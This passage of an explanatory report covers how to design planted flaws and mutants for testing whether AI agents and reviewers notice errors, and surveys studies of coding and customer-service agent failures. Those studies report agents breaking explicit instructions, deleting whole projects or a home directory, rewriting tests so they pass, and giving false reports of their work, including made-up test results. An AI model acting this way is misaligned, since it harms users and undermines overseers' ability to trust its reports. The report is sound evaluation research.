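# Making realistic planted flaws for testing AI agents at work

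## What is a planted flaw, and what must a good one do?

A planted flaw is an error that a tester deliberately puts into an AI agent's work to see whether the agent notices it. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a shell, a browser or a file editor. The tasks, files, messages and results it handles in ordinary use make up its work stream. The tester hides the flaw in that stream and knows exactly where it is and what is wrong. The tester counts a catch if the agent reports the flaw and a miss if it carries on as though nothing were wrong.

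Testers plant flaws because finished work shows little about how carefully it was checked. If an agent receives a spreadsheet with no mistakes, it can return the correct total whether or not it checked the rows. Waiting for real mistakes doesn't help much, because they are rare and turn up in unknown places, and the tester can't work out what share the agent caught without knowing how many went unnoticed. The agent's own account is also weak evidence, since a language model can write that it has verified the figures without having opened the file. A log of its actions would show whether it opened the file, but not whether it would have recognised an error there. Planting fifty flaws avoids these problems because the tester can count how many of the fifty the agent reports.

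Suppose a small company has an agent that maintains its billing program and writes a report of total late fees at the end of each month. Under the contract, customers owe a 2% late fee when a payment is more than 30 days overdue. A $1,000 invoice therefore has no late fee when it is exactly 30 days overdue, and a $20 fee the next day. The agent works from the contract, the program's code and tests, a file of payments from the bank, and requests from the accountant. It produces code changes and the monthly report. Any of these inputs or outputs can contain a mistake.

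The tester has to choose whether to test a working agent or a reviewer. To test a working agent, the tester puts the flaw in material the agent receives, such as the bank's file, and asks for the monthly report as usual. To test a reviewer, who can be a second agent or a person, the tester puts the flaw in finished work, such as a completed report, and asks the reviewer to find errors. These tests measure different abilities. The working agent has to notice the problem while doing something else and decide that it is worth interrupting the task. The reviewer already knows there may be errors, and one that gets credit for every finding can score well by reporting too much. A good score as a reviewer is therefore little guarantee that the same model will speak up when it is writing the report itself.

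### Keeping score

The catch rate is the share of planted flaws that the agent or reviewer under test notices and reports. If an agent silently repairs a flaw, the accountant never learns that the bank's file was wrong, so a tester can count silent repairs separately. An agent can get a perfect catch rate by flagging everything, so the tester also needs clean controls, which are the same items without the planted flaw. The false alarm rate is the share of clean controls in which the agent reports a flaw.

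A reviewer with respectable test results can still produce mostly false reports in ordinary use. Suppose it sees 50 flawed invoices and 50 clean controls, and flags 40 of the flawed ones and 5 of the clean ones. Its catch rate is 80% and its false alarm rate is 10%. At those rates, if only 2 invoices in 100 are wrong in ordinary use, it will flag about 1.6 wrong invoices and about 9.8 correct ones for every hundred it reads. That is roughly six false reports for each true one, and the accountant will soon stop reading the reports.

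Both rates depend on an oracle, which is whatever establishes that an item is flawed or correct. It can be a test suite, a recalculation or an expert's verdict. Recalculation is enough to check a late fee, but someone who knows the business has to judge a sentence in the report that explains why late payments rose in March. The oracle has to cover the clean controls as well, because if a "clean" invoice contains a mistake that the tester overlooked, an agent that correctly reports it loses points.

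Testers have several ways of making the flaws themselves:

- A mutation operator, which is a fixed rule that makes a small change to code, such as replacing "greater than" by "greater than or equal", turns a correct program into a faulty one called a mutant.
- A language model can write the error, either at the tester's request or by making a mistake unasked, which the tester then keeps.
- A tester can take a real document, paper or record and alter a figure or a claim in it.
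- A tester can change what a tool returns, what a file in the workspace contains, or an earlier step in the agent's trajectory (the recorded sequence of its steps, tool calls and tool results).
- A tester can replay a genuine past mistake, discovered later, by putting it back into the state of the work in which it first went unnoticed.

### Three precedents

Software engineers were planting errors in the 1970s, though for a different purpose: they wanted to know how many errors a program contained. Polytechnic Institute of New York's *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a report of January 1977 for the US Air Force, credits the idea to H. D. Mills and compares it to the counting of wild animals. A biologist catches some fish, tags them, releases them, and looks at the share of tagged fish in the next catch. In Mills's variant the tester adds known errors to the program, and a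 debugger who does not know which ones they are goes looking. A survey of testing methods from the US National Bureau of Standards gives the estimate from Mills's paper of 1972 as

$$E = \frac{I \cdot S}{K}$$

where $S$ is the number of seeded errors, $K$ the number of seeded errors that the debugger finds, $I$ the number of original errors that the debugger finds, and $E$ the estimated number of original errors in the program.

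When only a few errors are planted, finding one more or one fewer of them can change the estimate a lot. The Polytechnic report has an example with 80 original errors and 20 seeded ones. The debugger finds 25 errors, of which 6 are seeded and 19 are original. The estimate of original errors is then 19 × 20 / 6, or about 63. If 5 of the 25 had been seeded, the estimate would have been exactly 80, and with 4 it would have been 105.

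Seeding more errors reduces the effect of chance, but a bigger problem is that the formula assumes seeded and original errors are equally easy to find. If the debugger finds a share $p_s$ of the seeded errors and a share $p_o$ of the original ones, then $K \approx p_s S$ and $I \approx p_o E$, and the formula returns the true number multiplied by $p_o/p_s$. If seeded errors are twice as easy to find, the estimate is half the true number, and seeding more of them doesn't correct it. The Polytechnic report acknowledges that some errors are found quickly while others are consistently hard to find, and it offers two further models that sort errors into categories of difficulty. The same problem affects tests of AI agents. If planted flaws are easier to catch than real ones, an agent's catch rate on planted flaws overstates its catch rate on real ones by a factor of $p_s/p_o$.

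Another precedent comes from crowdsourcing companies, which pay large numbers of people online to do small tasks. They cannot check every answer, so they mix in "gold" items, whose answers they already know. In *Programmatic Gold*, Oleson and colleagues (2011) generated such items automatically, basing the errors in them on mistakes they had seen workers make.

Airport security is the closest parallel to testing agents at work, because it tests people during their ordinary shifts. Threat image projection inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The system does this to between 1% and 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was fictional. The airport records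 the hit rate, or catch rate, and European Union rules require extra training for screeners who fall below a threshold. The projections also keep screeners alert, which helps because people are worse at finding things that almost never occur. This improves security, but it also means the test changes the behaviour it measures.

### Three senses of realism

"Realistic" can mean that a planted flaw looks like a real mistake, that it is as hard to notice as one, or that a set of flaws has the same mix of types as real mistakes. A set can have any of these properties without the others.

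In the billing example, a fee of 20% instead of 2% looks like an ordinary typo, but a glance at the month's total reveals it. A fee error that affects only invoices whose number is divisible by seven would be very hard to notice, but no programmer would make it by accident. A hundred wrong comparison signs could each be realistic and suitably hard to find, but they wouldn't test whether the agent notices that a request from the accountant contradicts the contract.

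The airport research has the most direct evidence on appearance. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 professional screeners rate projected images from a sample of 600. The screeners judged 34% of the images to contain a visible artefact or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse where nobody would try to hide it. The figure was 8% when the threat appeared inside a piece of baggage and 65% when it appeared on loose items in a tray. Even a realistic gun makes an image unconvincing if it is in the wrong place, and the same is presumably true of a realistic bug in a file where it wouldn't plausibly occur.

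Traces of this kind are giveaways, which let the person or agent under test recognise the planted flaw without doing the checking the test is meant to measure. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners could search for artefacts instead of weapons. In their ratings, threats were easier to recognise in scenes that looked less realistic (a correlation of −0.53 between implausibility and difficulty), which suggests that fakes tend to be easy. The correlation needs some caution because both ratings came from screeners looking at the same images, and oddities are easier to see in an object that is in plain view.

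Judging whether planted flaws are realistically difficult requires comparing them with real ones. Monichetti and Snyder's *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (2000) laid out such a comparison for threat image projection, for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Screeners would be shown both real and fictional threats, and their hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections would be compared. For software, *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* used 17 Pascal programs that did the same job but had different authors. The experimenters made 408 versions, each with one seeded error, and measured difficulty by the average time until the program failed. Seeded errors varied widely in difficulty and could be arbitrarily hard to locate, as could the programs' own errors. Planted errors therefore need not be easy to find. The two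 kinds of error could still differ considerably in average difficulty, though, and Mills's formula uses the averages.

Buser and colleagues had unusually good data on how much imperfect realism matters: about 1.2 million projected images from 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, and nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose hit rate on the projections was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of catching the smuggled item. But the screeners caught 79% of the smuggled items, a smaller share than they caught of the projections. The projections could therefore be used to tell better screeners from worse ones, but they were too easy to give an accurate estimate of the share of real threats that would get through.

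Planted flaws may well be able to at least rank agents, but the airport data can't confirm this because Buser and colleagues had no usable record of false alarms. A screener who presses the button at the slightest doubt will score well on both projections and covert tests, so part of the agreement between the two could reflect readiness to press the button and not skill at telling threats from harmless objects. Clean controls would have separated readiness from skill. One agent may also be better than another at spotting giveaways, which would make even the ranking wrong.

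When planted flaws become too easy, they are less useful for telling people apart. In the same data, the average hit rate rose over the four years and the differences between screeners shrank. To reach a reliability of 0.7 (meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflects true differences between people), the airport needed 93 projections per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images once the average hit rate approaches 90%. They could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had just got used to the images.

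*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends a large library of threats that represents the prohibited items to be detected. According to a dictionary entry on *seeding*, errors seeded in software should likewise follow the usual distribution of error types and positions. Testers may have reasons to depart from a representative mix. In one of the two libraries that Buser and colleagues describe, 600 of the 1,000 images showed bombs, presumably because an airport least wants to miss bombs and not because most forbidden objects are bombs.

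A lopsided set of planted flaws does no harm as long as nobody treats its overall catch rate as a forecast. Suppose an agent catches 90% of wrong comparison signs and 30% of misread instructions. On a set with four wrong comparison signs for every misread instruction, it catches 78% of the flaws. If real mistakes come in the opposite proportion, it will catch 42% of them. A tester who records the catch rate for each type can recalculate the overall rate for any mix, provided that the set includes every important type. This depends on coverage, which is how much of the range of real mistakes the planted flaws represent. To forecast the catch rate on real mistakes, the tester also needs to know which mistakes agents make and how often.

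## What mistakes do AI agents make in practice?

The best evidence on which mistakes agents make, and how often, comes from studies published in 2026, and nearly all of it concerns coding agents. Two of the studies used records of real work, which show the mistakes that bother people but omit those nobody noticed. The others mostly used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers can score, often with tests hidden from the agent. Hidden tests catch many of the mistakes that people miss, but only on tasks chosen because tests could score them.

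Mistakes can usefully be sorted by where a checker has to look for them. A mistake in the product is in what the agent delivers, such as the billing program charging the late fee on day 30 instead of day 31. A mistake in the process is in how the agent worked. For example, it may have emailed the new invoices to customers when the accountant had asked to see them first, which is a mistake even if the invoices are correct. A mistake in the report is in what the agent tells the accountant, such as that all the tests passed when it ran none.

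### What developers object to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions of developers working with coding agents on 1,639 software projects between September 2024 and April 2026. A language model, GPT-5.4, searched each session for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass discarded almost half of these episodes because the conversation didn't support them, which left 16,118. Two people checked 200 of those and judged 93% of them genuine.

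In 38% of the episodes the agent broke an explicit instruction, for example to mark a task as done only after the developer had approved it. In 27% it misread what the developer wanted, and in 23% it misreported the state of its own work. Only 18% involved faulty code, which is what mutation operators produce. The agent misdiagnosed the technical problem in 12%, went beyond the request in 10%, and got a command or tool call wrong in 3%. The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several labels.

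About 90% of the episodes did no more than waste some of the developer's effort or reduce their trust, and only 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse. But agents corrected themselves without the developer's intervention in only about 45 of the 1,504 episodes where the conversation shows that the problem was fixed.

Tang and colleagues could not compare models because the larger of their two datasets doesn't record which model the agent used, and Claude models wrote about 95% of the responses in the other.

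### Mistakes in the product

In *FEATUREARC*, a benchmark by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), ten agents built 73 software features, each in two to ten stages. The agents ran on models that included Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. At each stage, the agent extended its own code from the stage before. Hidden tests scored the result, but the agent never learned the score. The agents passed 63% of first stages, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked as a whole.

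The most instructive failures are those where the agent seemed to have done everything properly. In 239 stages, it had no earlier failure to deal with, its checks covered every requirement and its own tests passed, but the hidden tests failed. Wrong logic or a misread specification explained 54% of these failures, and a missed case or an unfinished part explained another 24%. The hidden tests were reasonable. Wang, one of the researchers, examined 60 of these stages and found that the behaviour the agent got wrong was explicitly described in the specification in 34 of them. In the other 26, it followed from the specification or from the code the agent started with.

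Agents also break things that already worked, though studies seem to disagree on how often. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten models (four from Anthropic, three from OpenAI, and GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3) on 280 chains of 20 programming requests each, drawn from 140 Python projects. Depending on the model, agents broke at least one previously passing test in 23% to 43% of attempts at a chain. For all but one model, the most common cause of failure was breaking behaviour unrelated to the request. In FeatureArc, only 3.3% of the runs that ended with a working feature had broken older parts of the program.

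Much of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. The 3.3% figure covers only the final state and excludes runs in which the new feature failed. Including those runs raises it to 11%. Cuadron and Gupta counted any break at any of the 20 requests, even one the agent later repaired, and what broke was usually the agent's own earlier work. If each request had a 2% chance of breaking something, a third of 20-request chains would contain at least one break. So this kind of mistake can be common across projects even if each change rarely causes one. Its rank among the causes is less certain, because language models assigned the causes and no person checked the labels.

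Many product mistakes stem from a false belief about the existing code. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied the reasoning that four open-weight models wrote while attempting 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of realistic programming problems. The models were DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B. A language model split the reasoning into 76,537 checkable claims, and an agent compared each claim with the original code, the task description and the documentation. The agent rejected 13.5% of the claims about how the existing code behaves and 14.7% of the claims that a particular fix would work, but only 5.5% of the claims about what the task required. The researchers confirmed 86% of the rejections they checked by hand. They did not look for false claims that the agent had missed, so the true rates could be higher.

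One model added a function to validate some settings and assumed that the program would call it. The program never did, so invalid settings went through. This kind of mistake is typical. Over half of the confirmed false claims were about the right function or file but misstated what it does, while only one in nine referred to the wrong thing or to something that doesn't exist. A planted flaw that calls a nonexistent function would therefore be an unusual mistake for these models.

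False claims were common, appearing even in 97% of the successful runs, and most did no harm. But two thirds of the 188 failed patches traced back to at least one false claim. To test this link, Wang, Huang and colleagues replayed each failed run up to the point of submission and told the agent the correct fact. The agent then fixed the related defect 89% of the time.

The low error rate on requirements probably understates how often agents get them wrong in practice, because SWE-bench Pro describes the required behaviour in detail and real developers often don't. Misread intentions were the second most common complaint in the real sessions, and Tang and colleagues found that the request had left something important unspecified in 44% of those episodes. One developer who asked for pagination wanted explicit page navigation but got infinite scrolling.

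### Mistakes in the process

Coding agents test their work, but their tests are a poor guide to whether it is correct. In FeatureArc, 74% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing, but only 53% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50% of all stages. An agent that misreads a requirement can easily write the same misreading into its tests. Failing tests did not help much either. The agent's last test run failed in 367 stages, and in 321 of them the agent blamed an unrelated or older problem. It had run the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321 stages, though this would have shown whether the failure predated its changes.

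Agents rarely noticed errors that were already in the code. In stages after a failed one, they missed the earlier error 94.9% of the time, and every agent missed it at least 90% of the time. Three language models judged this from the transcripts, and a person who labelled 60 of the stages without seeing their verdicts agreed with them on 56. Nobody had told the agents that anything was wrong, so the figure applies to agents carrying out a task, not to agents asked to review work. Agents repaired the earlier error in 34 of the 50 stages where they noticed it, so noticing errors seems to be harder for them than repairing them.

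Errors that agents don't notice spread into later work. The agents passed the new tests in 70% of stages that followed a success and in 23% of those that followed a failure. Some of that difference could arise because hard stages come in clusters. Cuadron and Gupta checked for this by giving the models the same requests on the developers' own code, and found that the models failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often than on code with an unverified mistake in it. When the earlier work had passed its tests, later requests succeeded almost as often on the agent's code as on human code, so agent-written code was not in itself the problem.

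Agents also make mistakes when they review finished work. Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models review 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong, and the models were right 53% of the time. The four Claude models, the two GLM models and Kimi K3 caught between 5% and 23% of the wrong implementations. The three OpenAI models caught more but raised false alarms on 41% to 58% of the correct ones. These were genuine mistakes from the benchmark runs, so the results are a useful reference point for planted bugs. If a reviewer catches 80% of a planted set, the bugs may be easier to find than genuine mistakes.

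Another kind of process mistake is doing more than the user asked. In the sessions Tang and colleagues studied, agents treated a question about the code as permission to change it, or added infrastructure nobody wanted. The results can be much worse when an agent has access to someone's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents misusing such access. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and the rest pointed out weaknesses. The paper sorted the reports by product (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and ten others), not by model.

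The model's behaviour contributed to the problem in 168 of the reports. In 76 it pursued the wrong goal, for instance by changing a test to make it pass instead of fixing the program. In 50 it went too far. One agent that was supposed to delete only the files it had created deleted all of the project's code. In 27 it used a tool incorrectly. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because an unescaped "~" is command-line shorthand for that directory. Of the reports that showed whether the user could recover the files or undo the damage, 40% described losses that were at least partly permanent.

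The one study outside programming and file handling, *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested customer service agents for airlines, retail and telecom, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. A language model derived 551 business rules from the agents' instructions, their tools and general knowledge of the trade. Simulated customers then created situations in which the agent might break those rules. In one example, Alice asks for an extra bag on Bob's reservation, and the agent adds the bag, charges Bob's card and reports success.

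The DeepSeek agents broke 89 of the rules and the Qwen agents broke 121. The most common mistake was to give a tool a value that was invalid or had no source, which accounted for 43 of the rules broken by DeepSeek agents and 46 of those broken by Qwen agents. Agents also acted without a required check or confirmation (12 and 25) and did things that the circumstances forbade (13 and 22). About half of the rules that the DeepSeek agents broke, and over a third for Qwen, were not in the agent's instructions or tool descriptions. One example is the rule that Alice may not change Bob's booking.

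In about 60% of the faulty runs, the final state of the database did not reveal the mistake. Either nothing in it had changed, or the agent had written something that a correct conversation could also have produced, for example by making the right change before the customer agreed to it. A tester who only compares the final records would count these runs as correct. The counts are weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen with ordinary customers, though. In 504 runs with straightforward customers, DeepSeek broke only 6 different rules. The other broken rules came from about 1,000 further runs, in which the simulated customers stated false premises, withheld information or were otherwise difficult.

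### Mistakes in the report

False or overstated reports appeared in 23% of the episodes from real sessions. Typically, the agent says that a feature works or an upload has succeeded, and the developer corrects it in the next message. Tang and colleagues found that in over a quarter of these episodes, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, often by reporting that it had met a condition when it plainly had not.

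An agent can make a false report because its checks were inadequate or because it claims checks that it never made. Zhong and colleagues tried to draw a similar distinction in cases of damaged files. Where a public complaint showed how the agent reacted, the agent carried on as though nothing had happened in 68% of cases and acknowledged the harm in 21%. In the other 11% it made something up, such as test results or steps for recovering the files. Zhong and colleagues call this lying, but a public complaint is weak evidence of what the model had registered at the time. A tester who has the agent's log can more reliably tell inadequate checks from invented ones.

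In AgenTest, unsupported statements and missing disclosures made up only 6 of the 89 broken rules on DeepSeek and 8 of the 121 on Qwen. This may be because a customer-service agent has less to summarise than a coding agent that has worked alone for an hour.

### The mistakes that nobody noticed

Both records of real work contain only mistakes that somebody noticed and wrote about, which distorts the proportions of each kind of mistake as well as the total. Tang and colleagues point out that a developer may fix a small bug directly in the editor, in which case it never enters the data, whereas an agent that ignores an instruction usually gets a reply. The 18% for faulty code is therefore probably too low relative to the 38% for broken instructions.

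Suppose mistakes of type $i$ occur $n_i$ times and people notice and report a share $d_i$ of them. The type's share of the catalogue is then

$$\frac{n_i d_i}{\sum_j n_j d_j}$$

If an agent breaks 100 instructions and makes 100 logic errors, and people report 90% of the broken instructions and 30% of the logic errors, the catalogue will contain three broken instructions for every logic error. Planting flaws in the same proportions would underrepresent the mistakes that are hard to notice, where a careful agent is most needed. None of these studies measured the reporting rate $d_i$ for each type of mistake, so there is no good way to correct the proportions.

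The same problem affects the catalogues' data on when users notice damage. In 83% of the file-damage reports that record when the user found out, the user noticed at once. That can't be the rate for all damage, because people don't report a missing file if they never discover it's gone. The 8% of cases in which the victim remained unaware are in the collection only because security researchers reported them.

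Benchmarks can catch some of the mistakes that people in a session miss, since a hidden test can fail whether or not anybody was paying attention. But Wang, Huang and colleagues found patches that passed every test and were still wrong. In one of them, the model had left in an assignment with an unwanted side effect, reasoning that "tests won't check". Other mistakes go unnoticed until after developers have merged the code.

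### Why the mix keeps changing

In the real sessions, the number of complaints per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. The share of complaints about faulty code, wrong diagnoses and overreach fell, while the share about violated instructions and false reports rose. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than obedience or honest reporting, because code is easy to score by running it. That is plausible, but developers also moved from code editors to the command line over the same period. Within each setting, the share of complaints about violated instructions still rose clearly, but the rise in false reports was no longer statistically significant.

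Agents' mistakes vary widely by setting. Agents broke instructions in 49% of episodes on the command line and 32% in editors. They wrote faulty code in 8% of episodes on the command line and 23% in editors. People tend to hand over larger tasks on the command line, so they may see less of the code and miss more of its bugs.

A more capable model can make more mistakes of a given kind because it attempts more. Qwen3.8-27B solved 61 of the 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, against 44 for Qwen3.6-27B, but its reasoning contained 2.3 times as many false claims. It made almost twice as many claims overall, and most of the additional ones were about how the existing code behaves, which both models often get wrong. Wang, Huang and colleagues calculated that this shift toward claims about existing code would alone have raised the share of false claims from 9.8% to 11.7%, compared with the actual figure of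 12.0%.

Newer models make fewer of some mistakes. In BOBA, the share of attempts in which a request broke a passing test fell from 42% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 28% for Opus 5 and 23% for Opus 5.5. There is less evidence that newer models are better at noticing their mistakes. Opus 5.5 was the strongest model in FeatureArc, but it overlooked its earlier errors 95.2% of the time, slightly more than the average. However, in BOBA it repaired more of its broken tests without being prompted than other models did (30% by the next request, against 8% for Kimi K3).

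Mistakes also vary with the work. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) had language models list the types of failure in agents' trajectories from six domains. On average, the lists for two domains had only 14% of their combined entries in common. That figure depends on how similar two entries must be to count as the same, but it is low enough that a single permanent catalogue looks unrealistic. Cemri and colleagues revise a list whenever the agent system changes. The two records of real work will need similar updating, because they end in spring 2026, months before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were released.

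The types in the following table are broad enough to still apply after some of these changes. The percentages, which undercount quiet mistakes, are shares of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found in real coding sessions. A dash means they did not count that type separately.

| Where it sits | Mistake | Example from the billing work | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Wrong logic, or broken neighbouring behaviour | The late fee starts on day 30, or a change to the fee breaks refunds | 17.8% |
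| Product | Missing part | The new fee appears on invoices but not in the monthly report | – |
| Product | Misread request | The accountant wants fees per customer and gets them per invoice | 27.0% |
| Product | False belief about existing code or data | The agent assumes that the program already rounds the fees | 11.6% |
| Process | Broken instruction | The agent emails invoices before the accountant has seen them | 38.3% |
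| Process | Exceeding the request | The agent redesigns the invoice while correcting a fee | 10.2% |
| Process | Wrong command, path or target | The agent runs the report on last year's payments | 2.9% |
| Process | Skipped or inadequate check | The agent dismisses a failing test as an old problem | – |
| Process | Building on an unnoticed error | The agent uses February's wrong balances to calculate March's fees | – |
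| Report | False or overstated claim | The agent reports that all payments match without opening the bank's file | 22.6% |

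## How well do rule-based code changes stand in for real faults?

Researchers have compared mutants with real faults since the 1990s, mostly to find out whether mutants can be used to judge a program's tests. They have much less evidence on whether someone reading the code would find a mutant as hard to notice as a real fault, and that question matters more when testing an agent.

Suppose the billing program calculates the late fee as follows, and charges no fee on invoices that the customer has disputed:

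```
fee = 0
if days_overdue > 30 and not disputed:
    fee = amount * 0.02
```

A mutation tool finds every place where one of its operators applies and makes a separate copy of the program for each possible change. Five common operators could produce these mutants:

| Operator | Changed code | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a comparison | `days_overdue >= 30` | An invoice exactly 30 days overdue incurs a fee |
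| Replace a constant | `days_overdue > 31` | An invoice 31 days overdue incurs no fee |
| Replace a logical operator | `or not disputed` | Every undisputed invoice incurs a fee, even if the customer paid on time |
| Replace an arithmetic operator | `amount / 0.02` | The late fee on a $1,000 invoice is $50,000 |
| Delete a statement | the last line disappears | Nobody pays a late fee |

The tool has no information about what a late fee should be, so it produces the absurd $50,000 fee as well as the boundary error that affects only invoices exactly 30 days overdue.

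Some tools have many more operators. Gay and Salahirad, in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, used 31 of them on Java programs, including one that calls a method with a different number of arguments. One operator, which replaces a method's return value, produced 58% of their 32,002 mutants. A tester who picks mutants at random from such a collection will mostly get one kind of mistake, so picking a fixed number from each operator is better.

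Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, change the text of a program without changing its behaviour. For example, if a contract caps the late fee at $500, the program might contain the line `if fee > 500: fee = 500`. Changing ">" to ">=" makes no difference, because a fee of exactly $500 stays at $500. In a test of an agent, an equivalent mutant is a clean control mislabelled as flawed, so an agent that correctly reports nothing is marked as having missed a flaw.

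No program can recognise every equivalent mutant, although *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild* (Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues, 2024) describes work on identifying and suppressing them in Java. A simple safeguard is to keep only mutants that make at least one test fail. However, this also discards real errors that the tests are too weak to detect, and these may be the subtlest ones. An agent can also catch every remaining mutant by running the same tests, so the tester has to keep those tests hidden if the aim is to see whether the agent reads the code.

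### Do mutants behave like real faults?

A test suite's mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one of its tests fail. The score is informative only if suites that detect more mutants also detect more real faults. A mutant is coupled to a real fault if tests that detect the mutant also detect the real fault.

The Ochiai coefficient measures how similar the two are. If $F_m$ is the set of tests that fail on the mutant and $F_b$ the set that fail on the real bug, it is

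$$\text{Ochiai}(m,b) = \frac{|F_m \cap F_b|}{\sqrt{|F_m| \cdot |F_b|}}$$

Suppose a programmer counts the days overdue from the invoice date instead of the due date, and 4 tests fail. A mutant that changes 30 to 0 makes 9 tests fail, including 3 of those 4. The coefficient is 3/√(9 × 4), or 0.5. It would be 1 if the same tests failed in both cases and 0 if no test failed in both. Because the formula uses only test results, a one-character error and a page of faulty logic can have a coefficient of 1.

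*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known study of coupling. Earlier researchers had taken their real faults from two small C programs, and two teams had reached opposite conclusions about one of those programs. Just and colleagues searched the histories of five large Java programs and found 357 bug fixes that they could reproduce with a test and separate from unrelated changes. For 73% of the faults, the developers' new test, which exposed the real fault, also detected mutants that the older tests had missed.

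That left 95 faults. Stronger or additional operators, such as one that swaps two arguments of the same type, would have helped with 32 of them. No obvious operator could produce a suitable mutant for the other 63, about 17% of all the faults. In 37 of these, the algorithm was wrong and the developers had to modify or rewrite it. Another 7 came from code that should not have been there, and 5 from calls to a similar but wrong method. A billing program that calculates the late fee on the customer's whole balance instead of the overdue invoice could easily contain a fault of this kind.

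The 73% figure somewhat overstates how well mutants stand in for real faults. A new test often runs code that no earlier test reached, and it can then detect mutants there that have little to do with the fault. Tests that ran new code detected additional mutants 94% of the time, compared with 59% for tests that did not.

Mutants were useful for comparing test suites. Just and colleagues used software to generate 35,141 suites. For 194 faults, some suites detected the fault and others didn't. For 182 of those faults, the suites that detected the fault had significantly higher mutation scores, even when the researchers counted only mutants in code that both suites ran.

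Gay and Salahirad applied a stricter standard to 144 faults from the same collection, Defects4J. They mutated only the lines that developers had changed to fix each fault, and counted a mutant as strongly coupled if it made exactly the same tests fail as the real fault, for the same reasons. Only 9.9% of the mutants met this standard, but 51% of the faults had at least one that did.

Gay and Salahirad could have discarded 81% of the mutants by choosing operators that had produced well-coupled mutants in the past. I am wary of their ranking of operators, though.

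 Three of the best-ranked ones had produced only 2, 3 and 18 mutants.

The difficulty of a set of mutants also depends on which ones it includes. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (Luo, Moran and colleagues, 2018) studied eight techniques for ordering tests to find faults early. On average, the techniques performed about 20% better on mutants than on real faults. After the researchers removed trivial mutants and those made redundant by harder ones, the techniques performed about 3% worse on mutants. The best technique on mutants was also not always the best on real faults.

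### Mutants of neural networks and mutants from language models

A tester can plant a flaw in a neural network by changing the training program or data and then training a new network, or by altering a network after training, for example by adding noise to its learned numbers. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, compared flaws made in both ways with 86 real faults. They trained each network five times, because training involves chance, and recorded how often each test input exposed an error that the original network didn't make.

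If $p_m(t)$ and $p_f(t)$ are these frequencies for input $t$ on the mutant and on the real fault, their two measures are

$$\text{coupling strength} = \frac{\sum_t \min(p_m(t), p_f(t))}{\sum_t p_m(t)}, \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_t \min(p_m(t), p_f(t))}{\sum_t \max(p_m(t), p_f(t))}$$

Suppose a mutant always misclassifies 10 images, and the real fault always misclassifies those 10 and 30 more. The coupling strength is 1, but the overlap is only 0.25.

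Mutants made before training had the highest median coupling strength for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median overlap for 64, with ties counted in their favour. They still weren't very similar to the real faults, as the median overlap for individual operators was about 0.15 to 0.25.

The result suggests that a planted flaw is more realistic when testers put it where people make mistakes and let the consequences follow. In the billing example, the tester would change the fee rule and run the report instead of typing a wrong total into the finished report. But the operators used before training came from studies of real faults, which could also explain their advantage.

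Fixed rules also don't account for what a programmer is likely to confuse. Just and colleagues pointed out that replacing every method call with every possible alternative would produce too many mutants to manage. A language model can instead select a plausible alternative.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, built SMART, a tool that uses language models to generate mutants. It divides the code into small pieces, searches a collection of 130,000 real bugs for similar code, and shows the model six of those bugs as examples. They also trained most of their models on 13,760 mutants that were coupled to real bugs. In one case, the tool retrieved a bug in which a programmer had confused rows with columns, and the model introduced the same mistake into a program that counts the rows of a dataset.

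Across 1,991 real Java bugs, an average of 93% of the tests that revealed a bug also detected at least one of SMART's mutants, compared with 58% for an earlier method that also used language models. The average Ochiai coefficient rose from 0.26 to 0.38.

Some of this improvement came from producing more mutants. With one small model, SMART made 19,971 mutants of the Defects4J programs, while the earlier method made 7,623. With the largest of the openly available models, both methods made about 23,000, but SMART still raised the share of revealing tests that detected a mutant from 78% to 93%. Wang, Deng and colleagues compared SMART only with other methods based on language models, so their results don't show that it is better than fixed operators.

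### Are mutants easier to notice when reading code?

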